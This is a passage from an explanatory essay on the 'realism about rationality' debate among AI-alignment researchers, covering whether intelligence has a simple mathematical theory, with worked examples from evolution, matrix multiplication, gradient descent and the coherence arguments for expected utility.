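- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as widely capable as a person, will very likely be an "agent".

Another three concern belief:

- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity are fundamental to the theory of knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity is the program length K that Solomonoff induction uses to measure simplicity.
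- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively correct degree of belief to have in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesians who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree. Suppose Ann and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. Ann sees one toss land heads, so she thinks it 75% likely that the coin favours heads. Bob sees a different toss land tails, so he thinks it 25% likely. Once they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 50%. But if Ann isn't sure whether Bob watched the same toss as her or several others, she can't work out from his number alone how far to move. Yudkowsky once told a man at a party that, under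 this theorem, they couldn't agree to disagree. One of Ngo's readers thought this ridiculous, since neither man was an ideal Bayesian.

The remaining ideas are mostly about values:

- Morality is quite like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- "Coherent extrapolated volition" roughly makes sense. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The idea on Ngo's list is that such reflection would lead to much the same place whatever morally arbitrary accidents happened along the way.
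- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are really bad, even when they don't lead to any obvious harm.

The usual argument against contradictory preferences is that someone can exploit them. A woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with, three pence poorer. Ngo considers a person who is good at avoiding such traps. A realist still thinks something is wrong with her preferences even if she never loses the money, but Ngo isn't so sure.

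### Newton or the cavemen

In everyday life, we predict what people will do by treating them as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. Ngo agrees that this works well, though the model is obviously flawed. He asks what happens when we extend the model much further, for example by basing a theory of morality on it or by imagining a far more intelligent agent with the same beliefs and goals.

We might be in the position of someone using Newton's physics where Einstein's is correct. For the orbiting cannonball from the last section, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about one part in three billion. At half the speed of light its answer is about 13% too low, a serious error, but we know when to expect it and how to correct it. Or we might be like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space. They believe that moving things stop unless something keeps pushing them,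 and that "down" is the same direction for everyone. These are good rules for throwing a spear, but no small correction would make them work in orbit.

Ngo tries to cast doubt on the everyday model with a familiar metaphor in which slow, deliberate thought is a rider trying to control an elephant, which represents fast, automatic thought. People tend to identify with the rider. Ngo suggests identifying with the elephant instead, and seeing the rider as mostly inventing excuses for what the elephant does, though it occasionally does useful mathematics. On this view, it is less clear what somebody "would want on reflection", because the part that reflects isn't the part that does most of the wanting. One reader objected that facts about the brain can't settle who we are, because that depends partly on which parts of our minds we endorse. Ngo replied that people identify with the rider because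 they think it is consistent and open to introspection, so finding it less so should make them identify with it less.

### An argument about contradictions

The immediate prompt for the essay was a conversation with a friend. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine to accept that some of them conflict. His friend said that nobody can just accept a contradiction. It would be like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. (It is 3 × 17.)

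Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. Someone may like certain dishes and also want her tastes to be consistent, but if she likes the dishes enough, she may ignore the wish for consistency. The friend said that his own preferences about how to reason were far too strong to ignore, and that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his mind ran on a brain many times larger. Ngo thought that a much more intelligent agent could still be an odd collection of parts, as humans are, and that "beliefs" might describe it only very roughly. He added that there was perhaps "no canonical way" to scale up his own mind.

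The friend had some reason to expect trouble. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner that drew all the consequences of contradictory beliefs would believe everything. But a mind made of separate parts doesn't draw all the consequences, and making the parts bigger wouldn't necessarily change that. Kosoy thought that anyone who faces a moral conflict has to act, and so in effect chooses a consistent way of resolving it. That doesn't seem to follow, because people who face the Allais lotteries also choose something each time, and no utility function fits their choices.

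### One name for several claims

Ngo's friend seems to have accepted the whole package. But a person could easily accept some of it and reject the rest.

Chess has a perfect limit but no simple theory of good play. Shannon's exhaustive search defines the best move in every position, yet nobody can turn it into a short account of how grandmasters choose moves. A good theory can also exist without a perfect limit, as Ngo later argued about evolution. Whether there are objective norms of belief is a separate question. Many people think that evidence determines how confident we should be, but that nothing comparable determines what we should want. So someone can accept expected utility as a norm without thinking that morality resembles mathematics.

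Wei Dai, who has written about both decision theory and ethics for the same community, made a similar point in reply to Ngo. His earlier *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists answers to the question of whether there are facts about what one should value. According to one, most intelligent beings in the universe share similar preferences, because there are facts about what to prefer, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use, and advanced civilisations tend to discover both. The view at the other extreme is that there are no facts of either sort. Wei Dai says only this last view denies realism about rationality. The other five are compatible with realism, but some conflict with items on Ngo's list, so he doesn't think that list describes a single mindset.

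For instance, someone might believe that there is one correct decision theory, but that the values people reach through reflection depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. She would accept the claim on Ngo's list about an ideal decision theory and reject the one about coherent extrapolated volition.

Wei Dai hadn't decided which of the six was right. He had also written that it was "wildly implausible" for two humans to share everything they knew just by repeatedly exchanging degrees of belief. That is a reason to think Aumann's theorem has little to do with human arguments, but it doesn't count against the theorem as an account of ideal reasoners.

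Ngo accepted that the concept was a bit messy but defended it as a cluster, arguing that people who find one of the nine ideas natural tend to find the others natural too, even if nobody can say exactly what unites them. He may well be right, but a cluster of attitudes can't be true or false as a whole, so an argument against one of the ideas may not count against the others.

### Demski's review

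One reader welcomed the phrase because saying it was easier than having an endless debate about whether everything approximates AIXI. Demski, whose research was one of Ngo's targets, came to dislike it. At first he agreed that Ngo might have found a "crux" for many people, meaning a question whose answer would change their minds about the research, but he said it wasn't one for him. riceissa (2020) records in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* that Demski wrote that he didn't think there was "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things those words describe, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused.

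In a later review he was harsher and called the essay a straw man. He objected mainly that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, which he believed most people around MIRI would accept, and that the case for the research didn't depend on the answer.

Demski went further than Ngo, saying that an organism's fitness function strictly speaking doesn't exist, because each individual has its own surroundings. One may be born nearer to food than another. Biologists nevertheless consider fitness very important and don't seem to worry much about how real it is. It is part of the theory of evolution, which explains why animals have so much in common. Demski compared MIRI to someone telling biologists, before the theory of evolution existed, that they should want to invent such a theory. He compared MIRI's critics to someone replying that biologists could do without one.

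This is a strong reply to the view that a subject must be as tidy as mechanics to deserve a theory. It is a weaker defence of MIRI's methods, because Darwin didn't get his theory by first defining a perfect organism. It also doesn't show that a theory of rationality would be precise enough to be useful. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, suggests that Ngo doubted whether there was a mathematical theory to discover, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted whether having one would help make AI safe.

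Demski also noticed that "an exact theory of agents" could mean either understanding agents well enough to build one from scratch or predicting how they will behave. He believed that people would eventually reach that level of understanding. He expected the predictions to be rougher, because even someone who has built a learning system can't be sure exactly what it will learn. He thought some of Ngo's disagreement with MIRI might come from mistaking a claim about building agents for a claim about predicting them.

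### Electromagnetism, genetics or liberalism

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, was willing to defend a form of realism. He believed there was a neat mathematical theory of ideal rationality and that it mattered in practice for building rational agents. He also expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as the theory of electromagnetism.

Using the equations of electromagnetism requires details about particular materials. Two charged particles attract or repel each other about 80 times more weakly in water than in empty space, and the number is different for oil or glass. Engineers have to find the figures for each material and put them into the same equations. Filan could likewise accept that real minds are full of messy detail and still hope for exact laws that the detail fits into.

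Unlike Demski, he thought giving up this belief would change his work. He would be less interested in AIXI and the mathematical theory of learning, and more interested in observing what neural networks do. He would also look for another, higher-level property that mathematicians could describe better.

Demski asked why it should matter so much whether rationality was as real as electromagnetism or only as real as fitness. He also doubted that a theory of reasoning could be as independent of detail as Filan hoped. Even AIXI's probabilities depend on the programming language used to measure the length of hypotheses. If a hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its rival in one language but the same length in another, it starts out about a million times less probable in the first language and equally probable in the second. Filan admitted that this troubled him.

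They turned out to have been imagining different opposites of realism. Demski was thinking of population genetics, the mathematical part of evolutionary theory. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, and their offspring inherit it. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the gene spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. The arithmetic is exact, but models like this assume that generations don't overlap, and a biologist has to find the 10% by observation, much as an engineer has to measure how a material behaves.

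Filan had meant something much less precise. He thought that if realism was false, theories of rationality could be no better than theories of liberalism or explanations of why England had the first industrial revolution. Shah had imagined much the same. Demski also rejected the view that theories of rationality could be no better than these, and agreed that it would make a big difference if it were true. Filan said that electromagnetism and population genetics weren't so different, and that if pressed he was unsure which a theory of rationality would resemble more.

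They still disagreed about how much a theory of rationality could depend on the reasoner's own starting point, but much of the original quarrel had come from the example. Demski suggested that Ngo should have contrasted momentum with the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help someone when others are present. Filan concluded that the essay was "not fit for purpose", though he thought something like it had needed to exist. He has since marked the comment setting out his own position as one he no longer endorses.

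### Ngo's second version

Ngo found the review helpful and restated his view in 2020. He now distinguished understanding how a thing functions from understanding its nature, and said he had confused the two in the essay.

His clearest example is electricity. Someone who knows that current equals voltage divided by resistance can work out that 12 volts will drive 2 amps through 6 ohms. People could do this long before anyone knew that the current in a wire was a flow of electrons. Learning the nature of electricity then helped them explain cases that had puzzled them. For fitness, studying how it functions means looking at how hearts, nerves and other organs help existing animals survive. Understanding its nature means replacing a vague idea, such as the number and quality of an animal's offspring, with a precise one that connects to the frequency of genes.

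Ngo had previously thought MIRI was trying to learn how intelligence functions. Demski's review persuaded him that its researchers were first trying to understand its nature, and he accepted that this was worth knowing. But he doubted that they could learn it by studying what happens as intelligence increases without limit, which is how he interpreted the work on AIXI, decision theory and logical induction. (Demski objected to the inclusion of logical induction.)

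Thinking about extreme cases has worked in physics, where Einstein made progress by considering extreme speeds. Ngo wondered whether it would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. A mathematician before Darwin could have imagined animals that lived forever or had endless young. Ngo mentioned Thomas Malthus, who considered how populations grow in the long run, as a possible counterexample, but thought the main insights probably came from looking closely at actual plants and animals.

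Ngo added that even people who know the theory of evolution can't make sense of perfect fitness. If a rabbit could have unlimited young, its descendants would soon eat all the grass, and then the fittest rabbit might be one that could live on very little. Fitness depends on surroundings that the fit animals themselves change, so improvement has no end point. Ngo accepted realism about fitness but not about perfect fitness, and he suspected that intelligence was similar. We can say that one person is more intelligent than another without supposing that perfect intelligence exists. He had used the word "rationality" because it tends to suggest a perfect version.

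He therefore proposed two separate hypotheses. The first, the intelligibility of intelligence, is the claim that the best description of how intelligence works will be lawlike. The name comes from an earlier report by Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár, which Ngo hadn't seen when he wrote the essay. The second is realism about rationality, which he redefined as the claim that intelligence is well defined in the limit, judged by the best understanding anyone will ever reach.

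The new version is a clearer and narrower objection to agent foundations. Population genetics does not need the concept of a perfect organism, so a theory of agents might not need the concept of a perfect agent. Demski partly agreed with Ngo. He too was sceptical about the limit of perfect rationality and thought the field might have overemphasised it.

Even if the limit exists, it may not be good evidence about real agents. Perfect chess is well defined, but we can't infer from that what mistakes a particular chess program will make. Ngo seems to have recognised this. In a note added to the top of the original essay, he writes that the core disagreement is about how much we can learn from the limiting case about the AGIs people are worried about.

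By June 2020 much of his remaining disagreement was about method. In a reply to riceissa, he said he was very excited about imprecise theories of rationality and about "deconfusion", MIRI's word for getting clear enough about a subject to think about it without obvious muddle. But he didn't expect precise technical research to produce them, and he wanted the field to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

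The table gives the positions people took between 2018 and 2020, before Ngo changed his mind.

| Version of the claim | Accepted by | Rejected or doubted by |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is more like momentum than like fitness | Filan; Kosoy, for at least some aspects | Ngo; Demski |
| Theories of rationality can be much more precise than theories of liberalism | Filan; Demski | Shah |
| Intelligence is well defined in the limit | Filan, who expected a neat theory of ideal rationality | Ngo; Demski, in part |
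| There is a true rationality or a correct decision theory | Five of Wei Dai's six positions, though he was undecided himself | Demski |
| Morality is quite like mathematics | Ngo's friend | Ngo |
| The case for MIRI's research depends largely on realism | Shah, who thought realism the best argument for it | Demski |

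## Is there reason to expect a simple theory of intelligence?

Ngo thought that anyone who expects a simple theory of intelligence should give a reason for expecting one. When a reader asked why he had written about realism and not about his own view, he answered that his view was more a "default skepticism" than a hypothesis about intelligence. Most things are hard to formalise, and he asked why intelligence should be different. He added that many rationalists also expect particular existing formalisms to be useful, which is a more specific claim and so needs more support.

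How much this default proves depends on what we compare intelligence with. Someone who compares it with the things physicists study will expect to find a simple theory, while someone who compares it with the causes of wars won't. So most of Ngo's case rests on the messiness of the minds we know. He also pointed out that people mostly reason by linking vague concepts and recognising useful patterns, rather than by anything like a proof, and that nobody was close to formalising how they do it.

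Kosoy replied that a theory of reasoning needn't resemble the reasoning it describes. A programmer can fully understand the mathematics of a learning algorithm even though nothing in the program's memory describes that mathematics. Vague thoughts could likewise follow exact laws that the thinker can't see. Ngo agreed, but still counted the failure to formalise most of human reasoning as some evidence against such laws. He suspected that people who regard proofs as typical reasoning give this evidence too little weight.

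### Kosoy's ladder

Kosoy's general principle is that we shouldn't expect a theory to be simpler than a specification of what it is about. For example, nobody expects a short formula for the coastline of Africa. Africa is one continent among all those on all the planets in the universe, so a theory of its coastline has to include the information that picks it out. A theory of how planets form continents can be much simpler, because it only has to describe which shapes are possible and which are likely.

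She applies this to the sciences, placing mathematics and fundamental physics at the bottom of the ladder, with exact concepts and compact theories. Above them are the physics of molecules and of solids and liquids, then biology, the study of the Earth and the stars, psychology, sociology and economics. Each step up zooms in on something more particular, and the information about where to zoom in makes the theory messier. Scientists use mathematics on every rung, but models in biology and economics are less accurate, or contain more numbers that scientists have to measure or derive from the rung below.

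She places intelligence in a separate structure, which she calls a tower, rather than near psychology. At its base is a general theory of rationality, which she considers more fundamental than physics because it describes how anyone should arrive at beliefs, including beliefs about physics. Solomonoff induction and AIXI belong there, and so do some limits on computing. She includes the question of whether a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), because the answer is the same for all the usual models of a computer. The exact power can depend on the model, so exact running times belong one floor up. Higher floors add the hardware, the senses, the goals and the surroundings. A human brain is a very particular thing near the top, so we can learn little about the base from how messy the brain is.

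Ngo said this felt more like a restatement of the disagreement than an argument. People use intelligence to understand physics, but that doesn't make intelligence simple, just as we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is much more complicated. Another reader accepted that rationality is fundamental in some sense, but denied that everything fundamental in that sense must have a simple core.

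Kosoy's principle answers the objection from messy brains, but it doesn't show that intelligence has a simple theory. A subject that takes a long description needs a complicated theory, but it doesn't follow that a subject with a short description has a simple one. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet there is no short theory of good play. The same could be true of intelligence, even though "good performance in a wide range of environments" is a short description. Kosoy also appealed to Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler theories, but the simplest theory that fits the facts may still be long.

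### An exact law about fitness

Ngo's contrast between momentum and fitness relies on the fact that no biologist can calculate an animal's fitness from its traits. Filan didn't see why this should make evolution a poor subject for mathematics, and gave the Price equation as an example. George Price published it in 1970. When offspring inherit a trait exactly, it is:

change in the trait's frequency = cov(w, z) / w̄

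Here w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, w̄ is the population average of w, and z is 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 for one without. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how much having the trait is associated with leaving more offspring. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z.

Suppose half of a population has the trait and leaves two offspring each, while the other half leaves one each. The average of w × z is 1, because half the population scores 2 and the rest score 0. The average of w is 1.5 and the average of z is 0.5, so the covariance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Dividing by 1.5 gives a rise of 1/6 in the trait's frequency, from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting offspring gives the same result, since with 100 parents, the 50 with the trait leave 100 offspring and the other 50 leave 50, so 100 of the 150 offspring have the trait.

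The full equation has a second term for imperfect inheritance. If a tenth of the carriers' offspring fail to inherit the trait, this term subtracts 1/15, and the trait reaches only 60%.

The law is exact and holds whether the trait is a thick coat or a loud call. But, as with the spreading gene in the last section, somebody still has to observe how many offspring the carriers leave.

This weakens the original contrast, which did not separate whether a quantity obeys exact laws from whether we can calculate it from simpler facts. Both are true of momentum. Fitness obeys exact laws, but no formula gives an organism's fitness from its traits. So even if intelligence resembles fitness, it could have an exact theory whose inputs are hard to find. Shah, who shared many of Ngo's doubts, accepted that good estimates of fitness lead to precise predictions, and thought the essay would have been better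 without the example.

This sort of exactness is easy to achieve, though. The Price equation is an identity that holds for anything that leaves copies, so no observation could refute it. The theory of rational belief already has a similar law. Suppose two hypotheses each have a probability of 1/2, and some new evidence is twice as likely under one as under the other. Bayesian updating raises the first hypothesis to 2/3, by the same arithmetic that raised the trait's frequency to 2/3. But a reasoner can't learn from Bayes's rule how likely each hypothesis makes the evidence, and finding that out is usually the hard part. Ngo could accept both laws and still doubt that there is a simple theory of how minds find good hypotheses.

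### Do better algorithms get more complicated?

One reader who had shared Kosoy's view said Ngo's essay had given him a crisis of faith. He argued that even a simple problem can have a complicated best solution, and he thought that algorithms generally don't get simpler as they get better. For example, neural networks recognise handwriting better than any program people have written by hand, and the fastest known methods of multiplying matrices have become more and more complex.

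A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices, the method taught in school uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. For two-by-two matrices, that is eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by first adding and subtracting certain entries. His method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so a programmer can apply it repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Doubling n then takes seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. When n is 1,024, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications, and the school method needs about 1.07 billion.

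The number of steps in Strassen's method grows roughly as n to the power 2.81. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can achieve or get arbitrarily close to. ω can't be below 2, because writing out the answer takes n² steps, and many people conjecture that it is exactly 2.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced the known upper limit to about 2.3755 by 1990, and progress then became very slow. Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, explain that one approach, the laser method, had produced all the best results of the previous 38 years. Their version led to much larger and more complex optimisation problems than earlier ones, and their software could take many days to solve one. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*,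 used machine learning to search for better numbers. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) then lowered the limit by less than 0.00002. Up to this point the history fitted the reader's rule almost perfectly.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) describes it as a significant improvement that uses new ideas.

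| Date | Result | ω is at most | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| | School method | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.81 | 7 times |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | 5.19 times |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 5.17 times |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The proof lowered the limit about 28 times as much as all the refinements between 1990 and August 2026. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the argument is only 13 pages long. Other mathematicians soon reworked it. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), for example, reaches the same limit with a variant of a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) appears to claim a proof that ω is exactly 2. But the exposition of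 the 9/4 proof, dated 9 November, still presents 9/4 as the recent advance, so the stronger claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

So a better result can be simpler, and at least some of the growing complexity came from the laser method rather than the problem. Alman and colleagues had noted that the method could never get below 2.3078 from its usual starting point. But a short proof doesn't necessarily provide a short program. OpenAI's argument shows that fast methods exist without constructing one, and it gives no matrix size at which such a method would be faster than the alternatives. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites later work that supplies a "constructive and elementary proof" and an explicit algorithm, but nothing so far suggests that the algorithm is worth using in practice.

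Kosoy had answered the reader in 2018 by describing two ways the search for faster matrix multiplication might end. There might be a best exponent, with an algorithm that people can find and understand and a proof that nobody can beat it. Or the algorithms might get longer without limit as the exponent approaches its lowest value, until finding the next one is hopeless. In that case, she expected that mathematicians could at least prove it. Either way, they would understand how hard it is to multiply matrices, and she expected a theory of intelligence to provide the same sort of understanding. It would define intelligence and predict how it depends on the length of a program and the computing power available.

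The 9/4 proof makes the happier ending look more likely, but Kosoy pictured an algorithm simple enough for human mathematicians to find. People could follow the new proof within weeks, yet they had not found it in the 57 years since Strassen's discovery. A simple theory of intelligence might likewise be very hard to discover, even if it is easy to understand.

She also pointed out that the best algorithm is often unnecessary. The school method of multiplying matrices is simple, takes a known amount of time, and is good enough for most purposes. This is a fair point about matrices, where the simple method came first and the complicated ones improved on it. Nobody had an equivalent method for intelligence in 2018, though. Solomonoff induction is simple and has guarantees, but no computer can run it.

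### Planets and start-ups

Another reader thought that people should look for simple theories even if the early ones are wrong. He imagined two groups of astronomers, centuries ago, studying how the planets move. One group assumes that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and that since the circle is the simplest shape, they move in circles. The other group objects that nature always has exceptions, so nobody will ever find a simple model. The circles are wrong, but the reader argued that the people who eventually solve the problem will be successors of the first group, because the doubters have no way to make progress.

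Ngo replied that the story depends on using planets as the example. If the two groups were instead sociologists asking what makes people happy, or investors asking what makes start-ups succeed, the doubters could make good progress by experimenting, as biologists and inventors do, while their rivals might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions. He thought reaching instinctively for an example from physics was itself typical of realism about rationality.

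A third reader supported him with a well-known experiment in which shoppers were more likely to buy jam when they had fewer kinds to choose from. Popular writers turned this into a general law about choice. Supermarkets, which run thousands of such experiments, found that the effect depends on the product, the place and the time of year. Someone on the other side objected that planetary motion looks easy to formalise only because people have now done it.

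That objection has some force, since nobody could have known in advance which kind of subject planetary motion was. But Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits in the early 1600s because his best model of Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. The simple model was useful because its predictions were precise enough to test, and Kepler had measurements accurate enough to show they were wrong.

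Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes a modern version of this argument about cognitive science. Some researchers begin by working out how a perfectly rational person would do a task. They compare this with what people do, use the differences to identify limits such as poor memory, work out the best performance possible within those limits, and then repeat the process. Fleig-Goldstein argues that it makes sense to start with the more rational model because it is easier to refute. Suppose that in one model people remember every word on a list, and in a rival model they remember words only up to some unknown limit. A single forgotten word would refute the first model, but perfect recall would not refute the second, because the limit might be higher than the number of words on any list they have seen.

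This is a good reason to begin with an ideal, but it doesn't show that the final theory will be simple. Each round of corrections could add another limit, until the model is as messy as Ngo expects. The argument also depends on a steady supply of observations, but researchers in agent foundations rarely check their models against data in this way.

### What the 2010 report counted as evidence

Most of the arguments so far compare intelligence with some other subject. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) looks for evidence about intelligence itself. It asks how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that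 the Manhattan Project would come after the theory. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby thought the human mind was more like a Swiss army knife, a set of specialised tools.

Brain size is among the evidence for simple principles. If intelligence consists of special tricks, making a brain bigger shouldn't help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Yet brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to invent once an animal has a nervous system. (Nervous systems themselves may have required an extremely unlikely accident.)

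Salamon and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons to expect a simple theory of intelligence. Computers show that simple, general-purpose hardware can do a great many mental tasks. A general-purpose predictor like Solomonoff induction fits easily into 100 lines of code, if computing power is unlimited. They admitted that this doesn't show whether an equally general method could run on a real machine, or whether such a method would be simple.

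The "No Free Lunch" theorems count against a completely general method. Suppose a learner has seen three zeros and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every possible sequence is equally likely, it will be right half the time whatever rule it uses. One learner can do better than another only if its guesses suit its environment. So if there is such a thing as general intelligence, the many tasks it is good for must share some regularity. Another limit, suggested by Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, is that there may be no quicker way to predict the result of some physical processes than to let them run.

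The rest of their evidence was mixed. People are very good at things their ancestors had to do, such as seeing and finding their way, but struggle with long mental arithmetic. Human communities became more capable through general inventions such as the scientific method and specific ones such as potato farming. AI researchers had advanced with general tools such as Bayesian networks and specific ones such as Google's method of ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility and was extremely preliminary.

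Even that cautious verdict may be a little generous. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues reviewed many studies and put the correlation between brain size and intelligence in humans at about 0.24, so size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence. More importantly, a bigger brain can work better without anyone understanding why. The evidence about brains supports the claim that one design can do many things and improves with size, but we can learn much less from it about whether people can understand what such a brain has learned.

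### Simple rules, complicated networks

The success of large neural networks shows that a simple method for building AI need not produce AI that people can understand. Salamon and colleagues expected that if intelligence was intelligible, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and that people might be able to make it transparent enough to show that it was safe. If intelligence was not intelligible, they expected gradual progress through "black box" technologies too complicated to prove things about or control in advance. AI companies have since made rapid progress with a general method that is simple to state, but the systems it produces are black boxes.

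The central rule is gradient descent. A network with a single adjustable number, or weight, might predict an output by multiplying the input by the weight. If the input is 2, the correct output 6 and the weight 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16. The program then subtracts from the weight a small fraction of the error's slope, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. Here the slope is −16, so with a fraction of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. The next step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the correct value. Developers of large language models apply much the same rule to billions of weights, mostly to improve the models' predictions of the next word in a text.

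The results even show regularities. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a short formula to the errors of language models of different sizes. It implies that doubling the number of weights removes about a fifth of the error that comes from the network's limited size. Adding more of the same structure therefore helps in a predictable way, which is much what Salamon and colleagues were looking for in brains. But the formula predicts only a model's average error, not what the model will be able to do or how it will do it.

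To find that out, researchers have to look inside. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the answer's approximate size, another determines that the last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. No programmer would have designed it that way, but the team could describe the method once they had found it, so a system that nobody designed in detail may still be understandable. However, their explanation covers only one small skill among the enormous number the model has.

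Both sides can find some support in this. Kosoy can point out that a short description of the training method is enough to produce very capable systems, roughly as her coastline argument would lead us to hope. Ngo can answer that the training method isn't a theory of how the trained network thinks, any more than natural selection is a theory of how a rabbit digests grass. The reader who wrote about matrices made a similar point in 2018, saying that machine learning can output an algorithm that works well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about.

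Kosoy replied to Ngo that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics, and that deep learning was poorly understood because the field was young. The field's youth explains less now than it did then, although working steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Kosoy and Ngo also disagreed about what existing theory had contributed. Ngo accepted that computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, was evidence for realism, but he didn't think it had been important to deep learning's success. Kosoy said it had played a minor role, since some successful methods were adapted from simpler ones with proven guarantees.

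A deeper theory of rationality might still lead to much more efficient machines. The forum post *is there a compute efficient algorithm for agency* doubts that a core insight into rationality would bring such a gain suddenly and across the board. The discussion includes a possible exception involving matrices. Newton's method for reducing errors takes account of how the slope itself changes. In the example above, it would move the weight from 1 to 3 in a single step. With a million weights, it has to work with a matrix of a million rows and a million columns, which usually takes far too much computation. A practical way of multiplying matrices in about n² steps might make the method feasible. The 9/4 proof doesn't provide one, and finding one would be more an advance in arithmetic than an insight into rationality.

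The abilities of current systems also bear on Ngo's later question, whether intelligence is well defined in the limit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing minds on a single scale. They expect AI to remain "strange", better than humans at some things and worse at others, in unfamiliar combinations. This is consistent with a simple theory of learning, because the No Free Lunch theorems already imply that a learner's strengths depend on what it has learned from. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to understand real systems by imagining one that is simply more and more intelligent, since a mind may be able to improve in many different directions.

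## Do theorems show that capable agents come to resemble the ideal?

If a mind can improve in many different directions, it needn't become more like an ideal agent as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and others have argued that it will, at least in one respect. Their coherence argument is that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility will sometimes throw away things it cares about, and that training, competition or the agent's own efforts will tend to stop this waste. Many people dispute the argument's prediction about real agents, though hardly anyone disputes the mathematics it uses.

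### The money pump

An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can be used as a money pump. If it starts with tea, it will pay $1 to swap the tea for cocoa, $1 to swap the cocoa for coffee and $1 to swap the coffee for tea. Each round costs it $3, so if it began with $30, ten rounds would leave it with only the tea.

Shah states this as a small theorem. Suppose an agent names the price it would pay for each switch between two possible worlds. If no series of paid switches brings it back to the world it started in, its preferences can't contain a cycle. The proof is the money pump, since any cycle would provide such a series.

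But an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility. People who make the Allais choices, for example, needn't have cyclic preferences. To reach expected utility, defenders of the argument usually turn to a theorem from the 1940s.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery too.) They showed that the agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

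- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both gambles give Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

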